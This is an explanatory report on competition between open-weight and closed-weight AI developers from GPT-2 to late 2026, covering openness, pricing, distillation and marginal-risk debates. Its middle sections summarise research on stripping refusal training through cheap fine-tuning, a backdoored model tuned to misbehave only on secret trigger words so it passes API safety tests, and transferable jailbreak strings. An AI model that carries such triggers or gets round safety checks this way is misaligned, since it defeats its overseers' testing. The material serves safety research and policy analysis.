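# How open-weight and closed-weight frontier AI models press on each other's capability and safety practice

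## What publishing a model's weights changes

Some companies that build large AI models release them as open-weight models, publishing the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Others build closed-weight models, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The two kinds compete for the same customers, and their developers read each other's papers, use each other's products and watch each other's prices. So a decision on one side about what to charge, what to reveal or what to hold back for safety can change which choices make sense for the other.

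### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, and a trained model's weights are stored as a file of these numbers. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, training exposes the network to an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

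Whoever has that file can use the finished model, a process called inference. A computer passes a request through the model's layers and calculates an answer without changing the weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It uses only about 104 billion of them at any one step because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through part of the network. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding every weight to four bits cuts that to 1.4 terabytes, still far too much for an ordinary home computer, as the Chinese news site IT之家 pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Meta's smaller Muse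 Spark, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two high-end Apple desktops, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Running the largest models requires owning or renting many servers.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. It changes the weights and needs much less computing power than pre-training. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to teach them to decline harmful requests (refusal training). Because this training is stored in the weights, anyone who has them can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning, as researchers have done repeatedly since 2023.

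Other protections, called system-level safeguards, belong to the system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content filters. System-level safeguards include classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content), monitoring of how customers use the service, and account bans. All of them require control over the computer that runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer has no reason to use these safeguards.

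### Open-weight and open-source models

News coverage often uses "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably. In software, open source means users get the source code and a licence to use, change and redistribute it with few conditions. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the training data and training code, which a well-funded group could use to rebuild the model. Most developers keep those private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none supplies the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

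A few groups do publish everything. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases much, but not all, of the training data.

Licences differ too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, distributes the October 2026 revision of its V4.1 Flash model under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Metro Libre reports in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* that a company must sign a separate agreement if it sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year. Products with over 100 million monthly users must display the model's name, according to the same report.

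Withholding the training data is a serious obstacle to science, because nobody can replicate the training without it, but it does little to prevent misuse. Anyone with the weights can run and retrain the model, and a licence does not stop people who are willing to break it.

### Which controls a developer keeps

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to APIs that let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and finally to downloadable weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary at that last step, because a developer that hasn't released the weights can still update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down. The table shows the difference for each control.

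| Stage | Control | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Filtering dangerous material out of the data | Available | Available; the gap remains unless someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Training | Refusal training | Available; users cannot reach the weights to undo it | Available; anyone with the weights can undo it |
| At release | Choosing who gets access | Available, and the developer can change its mind later | Available only until the weights are public |
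| At release | Classifiers on requests and answers | Cover every request | Cover only the developer's own service |
| After release | Monitoring | Covers all use | Covers only the developer's own service |
| After release | Account bans | Cut the user off | The banned user can download the model |
| After release | Patching | Replaces the model for everyone | The developer can publish a fixed version, but old copies keep working |
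| After release | Withdrawal | Ends access | Removes one download page; other copies remain |

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still apply safeguards on its own service. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers about twelve days before it posted the weights, and until then it had every control available to a closed-weight developer. It can still run classifiers and ban accounts on that API, but people can now use the model without going through it. As the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers cannot apply such measures universally once the weights are out. Removing a model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face deters casual users, Bengio and colleagues note, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere.

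Data filtering survives release better than other controls, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows roughly how much it achieves. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training data. On xdev-bench-hard, the company's in-house test of cyber skills, the published model solves 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to Metro Libre. That reduction is fairly modest, and it applies to only one model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, in results that IT之家 reproduced, so a person who wanted the missing skill could download V4.1 Flash instead.

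The closed column shows what a developer can do, but none of these measures is reliable against a skilled attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite a single crowd-sourced exercise that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of leading models. The measures also depend on the weights staying secret. No weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but a thief would get the most capable models with none of the outer protections. Open-weight models can also weaken the safeguards of closed ones, since attackers may study an open model at leisure to find flaws that similar closed models share.

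Supporters of open weights acknowledge the loss of control. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, though not Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The letter argues that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders never see, and that when there are only a handful of closed providers, each is a single point of failure. Both positions depend on how dangerous a given model is, which the table doesn't show. Losing every control in the last column matters little if the model is too weak to do serious harm.

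### What users gain

The benefits of publishing weights, like the losses, come from users having their own copy. They can run the model on private machines, so no data goes back to the developer. OpenAI made this case for its own open-weight models in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), citing governments whose data cannot leave the country. Users can also adapt the model. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and add that groups without hundreds of millions of dollars could not build on an advanced model if nobody published one.

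The provider of a closed model decides when to retire it. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keep Claude Fable 5.2, its flagship of November 2026, available for at least a year after launch. A downloaded model keeps working for as long as its owner has the hardware, and the provider cannot change the rules on what customers may do with it. While defending itself against an intrusion by an OpenAI model in 2026, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model because closed ones restricted cybersecurity work, as Business Standard reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

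Some research requires a model's weights, including studies of its internal workings and some of AISI's safety work. Outsiders with access to the weights may also find flaws that the developer missed.

In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. Mozilla attributes the production gap to poor tooling rather than the models' abilities, which seems plausible given that only 17% of respondents complained about performance.

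### Who publishes and who withholds

According to Mozilla, the top four models on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, were closed at the start of September 2026, and the next four were open. The main developers' positions in December 2026 were as follows.

| Developer | Weights withheld | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | – |
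| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 series | Gemma series |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | Muse Spark Open, Muse Glimmer |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | Most other Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI (China) | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek (China) | – | V4.1 Flash |
| Zhipu (China) | – | GLM-5.2 |
| Mistral (France) | – | Large 4 |
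| Nvidia (US) | – | Nemotron series |

The newest closed models were all released within ten days of one another in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. A company can treat customers differently in this way only if it has not published the weights. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral released Large 4 at about the same time as Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

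Four firms in the table publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. They tend to publish smaller or older models and keep their best ones closed. Meta is the clearest example. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the idea that safety requires concentrating AI in a few hands, and the company said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. By October Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said Meta generally holds back its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, TechCentral.ie reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

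Alibaba has been less consistent. In 2025 it withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, while publishing those of most of its other models, as Understanding AI noted in *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Business Standard counted Qwen3.8-Max among the open-weight models in August 2026, but three months later Alibaba released Qwen4-Max only through an API.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their supply depends partly on the Chinese government. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring government approval before developers share frontier models abroad. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought the reaction to the proposal was overblown, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies, but they also thought it would create a framework that the government could tighten later.

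### Four channels of pressure

Open and closed developers affect one another through price, published technique, access to outputs, and expectations about safety. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to a published model, and *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Tom's Hardware) notes that rival hosts have undercut DeepSeek's own rates in the past. A closed developer therefore has to justify charging more than those hosts do. Technical papers and downloadable weights let competitors copy a training method or a design without paying to discover it. A rival who can buy enough of a closed model's answers can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. A closed model's refusal protects the public less once an open model of similar ability will answer the same question. Governments and customers also judge new open releases against the tests and restrictions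 that closed developers adopt.

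## From GPT-2 to Llama 3.1: openness becomes a competitive strategy, 2019 to 2024

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish its weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses its researchers feared, including misleading news articles, online impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI instead published a version about 8% of the size, and also withheld the training data and training code.

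### GPT-2's staged release and the move to an API

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. Its researchers knew that other groups could reproduce the model, so they expected to gain time at most. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes that time as a chance to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models. The case for publishing the model had received little careful attention, so *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set it out on the fast.ai website the day after the announcement.

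In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release." It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, pausing after each to see how people used it. Selected partners would study the larger versions before their public release.

| Date (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could already reproduce the full model |
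| May | 355 million | Many groups could train a system of similar ability to this version |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2; 72% of readers in one cohort found its articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far"; readers gave the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version |

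A developer that withholds a model partly relies on others to withhold theirs, and developers were already watching one another's releases. Hugging Face adopted a similar staged approach, as did a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the public sizes of GPT-2 and a similar model. OpenAI cited other groups' progress when it decided that the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was safe enough to publish.

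The finding on misuse is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the smaller models. OpenAI published it on the day it released the full model, and acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Other groups had also released larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 protected very little by November.

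MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered staged release worth repeating, but the company did not use it for GPT-3. From June 2020, customers could use the 175-billion-parameter model only through an API. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons: sales would fund its research, few outside organisations could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off abusive users. Releasing GPT-2 for free had not reduced OpenAI's sales, but now that the company sold API access, a free model as good as GPT-3 would.

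### LLaMA and Alpaca

Meta launched LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published the code but gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. The weights had leaked by 3 March, according to a timeline in an internal Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Not long before, the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had also leaked. The company had planned to offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

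LLaMA was a base model, meaning it could continue a piece of text, but nobody had yet trained it to follow instructions. By 12 March, hobbyists had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, though too slowly to be useful. Six days later, a programmer had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook by rounding the weights to four bits.

On 13 March a Stanford group showed how cheaply someone could add the missing training. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from 175 instructions and answers written by people. The group used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3.5 family, to produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on those examples for three hours on eight chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison Alpaca won 90 contests and text-davinci-003 won 89, but five of the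 student authors were the judges, so this was more a quick check than a proper evaluation.

Alpaca depended on both an open-weight and a closed-weight developer. Meta supplied the weights and an OpenAI model generated the training examples, although OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. The Stanford group restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because of those terms. They soon took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

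Alpaca probably did not depend on the leak, because Meta had meant to supply the weights to applicants such as university labs. The leak mattered more for people who would not have qualified. Within days Eric Wang, a developer, had published code that reproduced Alpaca's training on a single gaming graphics card. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to adjust them. Users could share that small file separately from Meta's weights. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) compared the burst of activity to the one that followed Stable Diffusion.

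### GPT-4 without the details

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, the day after Alpaca. The accompanying 98-page paper left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, Kahn (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said competition was the main reason, because OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate the model quickly. Sutskever thought safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do serious harm.

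The dates don't fit well with this being a reply to open-weight models. LLaMA had been out for eighteen days when GPT-4 was released, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had finished training 218 days before its release. No open-weight model came close to it at the time. OpenAI had more reason to worry about other well-funded companies such as Google.

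Because of the secrecy, open developers could no longer read how the leading model was built, but anyone with an API account could still collect its answers. The main technical dispute that spring was over how much training on those answers could improve open models.

### The "no moat" memo and the imitation study

Fortune (2023) reported that Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated the memo inside the company in early April. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI were both losing to open source because outside developers could improve models faster. A LoRA update cost about $100 and took less than a day, and people could build on each other's updates. He therefore expected thousands of people improving a small model to overtake a company that kept retraining a giant one from scratch. He believed the best small models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and asked who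 would pay for a restricted product when a comparable one was free and unrestricted. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and learn from what outsiders did with them.

Sernau also thought tight control was self-defeating, because the more Google and OpenAI restricted their models, the more attractive open models became, and anyone with a forbidden purpose could use those instead.

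Few people with a stake in the question fully endorsed the memo. Patel and Ahmad, who published it on 4 May for the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepted that it was genuine but rejected its conclusions, according to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real*.

Sernau's evidence on quality included Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers had built from LLaMA for about $100. In their test, users preferred Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. All seven of Koala's builders then joined a study that undercut this kind of result, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). The team fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About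 70 crowd workers compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

The researchers then tested the same models on benchmarks with right and wrong answers, where most of the apparent progress did not show up. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after training on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. The models did not improve on tests of coding and general knowledge either.

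The imitation models had learned to write like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge seem to have mistaken confident, tidy answers for correct ones.

The study did find that narrow imitation works. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers resembling the test, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's. The imitation models also produced less toxic text and declined some requests, as ChatGPT did, so some of the effects of OpenAI's safety training spread to models it didn't control.

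Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the base models, since using a larger one helped much more than adding imitation data. They inferred that companies could defend a lead built on data, computing power or better algorithms, but that a company that only fine-tuned someone else's model was easy to copy.

The Berkeley study has held up better than the memo on their main disagreement. Cloutier and colleagues, also writing for SemiAnalysis, tested the models of that period on four benchmarks and scaled the scores so that the best result on each was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7. Llama 2 70B, which Meta published two months after the memo leaked, averaged 39.9. No open-weight model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024. Meta took what Sernau had called "the hard path" by training a model from scratch that was 31 times the size of the largest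 one in the Berkeley study.

Sernau has also been wrong about customers so far. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, even though capable open-weight models were available for much less. He was right that secrets would not stay secret for long and that people would turn to open models for uses that closed ones restrict.

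The study's title now looks too strong, though. The Berkeley group had allowed that imitation might work with far more data or a better base model, and later developers had both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that developers have distilled a strong reasoning model with about 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the Berkeley group's maximum. It thinks such training may reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability several-fold, though probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

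### Why Meta gave Llama away

Sernau named Meta as the one clear winner. Because outsiders were building on its architecture, Meta could take their improvements straight into its own products, and he wrote that it had "garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor". In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use them. Meta may have learned the value of openness from the leak, but that can't fully explain the release, because it had already shared the weights of an earlier language model, OPT, in 2022. Mark Zuckerberg's stated reason, according to Fortune (2024), was that an open ecosystem would produce more progress because more developers could build with the technology.

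Meta made a fuller case for openness on 23 July 2024, when it published Llama 3.1 405B and Zuckerberg released an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models help protect privacy and that outside scrutiny makes them safer, but he was also unusually frank about the business reasons. Meta earns its money from advertising, and "selling access to AI models isn't our business model," he wrote in a passage quoted by TIME. Such sales were central to OpenAI and Anthropic, so if a free model pulled down the price of AI, their revenue would fall while Meta's would barely change.

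Meta also stood to gain from the lower price. It wanted AI features throughout Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so it was better off if models were cheap and available from many suppliers. Economists call this commoditising a complement, which means pushing down the price of something that makes a firm's own product more valuable. Zuckerberg wrote that developers could run the new Llama on their own hardware for roughly half the cost of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

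Zuckerberg worried as much about depending on a rival's closed model as about price. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want a rival's model to limit Meta in the same way. To avoid that, Meta needed other companies to write tools for Llama and tune their chips to it, which they would do only if they could use it themselves. He also thought that publishing Llama gave away little, because competitors would soon have something as good.

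The licence followed the same logic by letting Meta refuse permission to companies with more than 700 million users, as *Mark Zuckerberg Goes to Bat for Open Source AI* noted. This restriction applied to very few firms, but they were the ones big enough to use Meta's work to compete with it.

It is harder to show that Llama forced closed developers to cut prices in these years. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. Both came out before Llama 3.1 405B, when open-weight models still scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo. More efficient models and competition among closed developers explain those price cuts at least as well as Llama does. Zuckerberg's reasoning also suited a company that was behind, since the owner of the best model gives up more by publishing it. Meta has since kept its own strongest model closed.

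### The lag as it looked in late 2024

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Its researchers had compared benchmark scores and training compute across hundreds of notable models released since 2018. TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

Epoch AI argued that the lag was useful to governments and AI companies because it gave them time to assess a new ability before it appeared in a model anyone could download. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME that if the lag grew, regulators could concentrate on closed developers, where dangerous abilities would appear first. If it shrank, she said, they would have to think much harder about open models, which have no central party to regulate.

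TIME expected the gap to shrink further if Meta published Llama 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed it first with V3, released in December 2024, which scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' scale. GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag for that year at four months.

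## Removable safeguards and the argument over marginal risk, 2023 to 2024

Before releasing Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta had testers attack the chat versions and used human feedback to train the models to refuse harmful requests. In October, two groups of researchers reported how much of that safety training a user could undo by fine-tuning the published weights, and how much it cost to do so.

### What it cost to remove refusals

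In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested one open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and one closed-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They put together 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that got the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

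| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them, written to weaken refusals (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, the Stanford group's instruction data | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
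| Dolly, a similar public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each dataset.

The last two rows involve no attack. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers that developers used to make models more helpful, but training on them still weakened the safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its earlier training while learning something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. The effect was much smaller than in the deliberate attacks, but it's easy to miss. In their example, a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren could weaken the model's safeguards without testing for the change.

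The other group worked on the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on training data and the rental of a single graphics processor, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, or 95%, while the fine-tuned model refused five. The fine-tuned model also refused only five of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a test that other researchers had written.

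Removing the refusals did not make the model worse at anything the group measured. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on a test of common sense rose by the same amount. Even without retraining, the Llama 2 chat models refused only 35% to 55% of the AdvBench instructions when prompted with a simple trick. Lermen and colleagues kept their altered weights, their dataset and the details of their method private.

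By July 2024, the cost of removing safety training had fallen further, to less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). Researchers later tried to design safeguards that would survive retraining. The problem came up again in 2026 with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a much stronger model.

Both studies measured whether a model would answer, and Qi and colleagues also measured whether the answer broke a usage policy, but neither study measured whether the answer would help anyone do serious damage. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that judging the size of the harm would take experts in each field. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of the time had limited potential for misuse and worried more about later ones.

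### The same weakness in closed models

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples, without giving them access to the weights. Researchers overcame the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20. As far as they could tell, the examples never set off OpenAI's checks. In every comparison in their results table, the closed model ended up with a higher harmfulness rate than the open model they tested.

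OpenAI had options that Meta lacked, and Qi and colleagues tried several of them. An API owner can inspect training examples before using them. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions, while GPT-4 flagged all 100, so a better filter was possible. But no tool they tried flagged the ten examples that looked harmless. Inspection also means reading customers' data, which may be confidential.

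An owner can also add its own examples of refusals to the data a customer uploads. Mixing 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the ten harmless-looking examples, the rate fell from 87.3% to 13.0%. Both models were still less safe than they had been at the start.

Finally, the owner can test the finished model and refuse to serve it if it fails. The researchers showed that a determined customer could get around this too, by training a model to misbehave only when a request contained certain secret words. The model scored 4.2% on the normal test and 63.3% with the secret words.

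None of these measures is reliable alone, but the owner can combine and improve them. Toh and Jain (2026) add in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can detect and revoke a model that someone has altered through its API. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, which gave the company a chance to tighten the service for everyone.

Even so, the finding weakened the simple contrast between safe closed models and unsafe open ones. Qi and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning APIs brought the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and warned regulators against assuming that customers could not modify a closed model. Anyone assessing the added risk of an open release therefore had to compare it with closed models as they actually were, including the flaws in their safeguards.

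### Measuring what a release adds

That comparison underlies marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. A model with no safeguards adds very little danger if it only recites facts from Wikipedia. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on threat analysis in computer security. Most of its 25 authors came from universities and civil society, but some worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

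They worked through the steps for one type of cyber misuse, the automated search for flaws in software.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Searching for software flaws, as of February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much danger there is without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free, and need only one flaw that works |
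| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws, layer their protections, and pay outsiders to report problems |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open-weight models add, compared with a stated alternative | The authors knew of no successful malicious use; closed developers would also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| 5. Ease of defence | How far new defences could offset the addition | Models can improve flaw-finding tools and explain malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
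| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and stronger models do not sharply favour attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but when they applied the same procedure to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found it considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model lets someone with no skill produce them, and users can fine-tune it to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them was no longer practical. The harm had already happened in several documented cases.

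The group also reviewed seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models, each on a different threat, and judged six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk. They thought much of the disagreement over open weights came from researchers addressing different steps of the procedure and then treating their conclusions as if they conflicted. On biological weapons, for example, one study had shown that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Two others found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what an attack would require.

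The paper acknowledges two gaps in its procedure. The procedure does not weigh the added risk of a release against the benefits, so it cannot settle whether to publish. It also covers only threats that someone has already thought of.

Its answers also go out of date, which has turned out to matter more. The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption in step 6 that better models would not tip the balance towards attackers. By June 2026, Zhang could cite early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking the balance might favour attackers, at least in the short term. The evidence on biology changed too. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. These changes are reasons to repeat the analysis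 for each new generation of models, but they do not show that the 2024 answers were wrong for the models of that year.

### The case for withholding some future models

The main opposing argument had appeared a few months earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and her colleagues accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm in most software and AI development. They also thought that existing models probably fell short of the most extreme dangers. But they argued that some models would soon be so dangerous that they should not be published, "at least not initially."

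A well-known defence of open software is that openness helps the people who fix flaws more than the people who exploit them. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to AI. It is often true of ordinary software, because a patch usually solves the problem completely and automatic updates deliver it quickly. But developers don't understand the inside of a large model well enough to locate the cause of a dangerous behaviour, and their fixes tend to be partial.

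Most users have a reason to install a software update because it normally protects them, but a safety update to an AI model often removes an ability, and the people who most wanted that ability will keep the old version. The group called its conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative because the balance would vary across models and uses.

They also had an example of open weights being used to attack closed models. Researchers had used Llama 2 and another open model to generate strings of text that defeated those two models' safeguards, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

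Seger and colleagues recommended risk assessments that include what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. They did not want developers to keep everything secret, so they looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. They also wanted common standards for which parts of a model to publish, and government enforcement where the stakes were high enough. A model that was too risky at first might become safe to publish later, once society had better protection.

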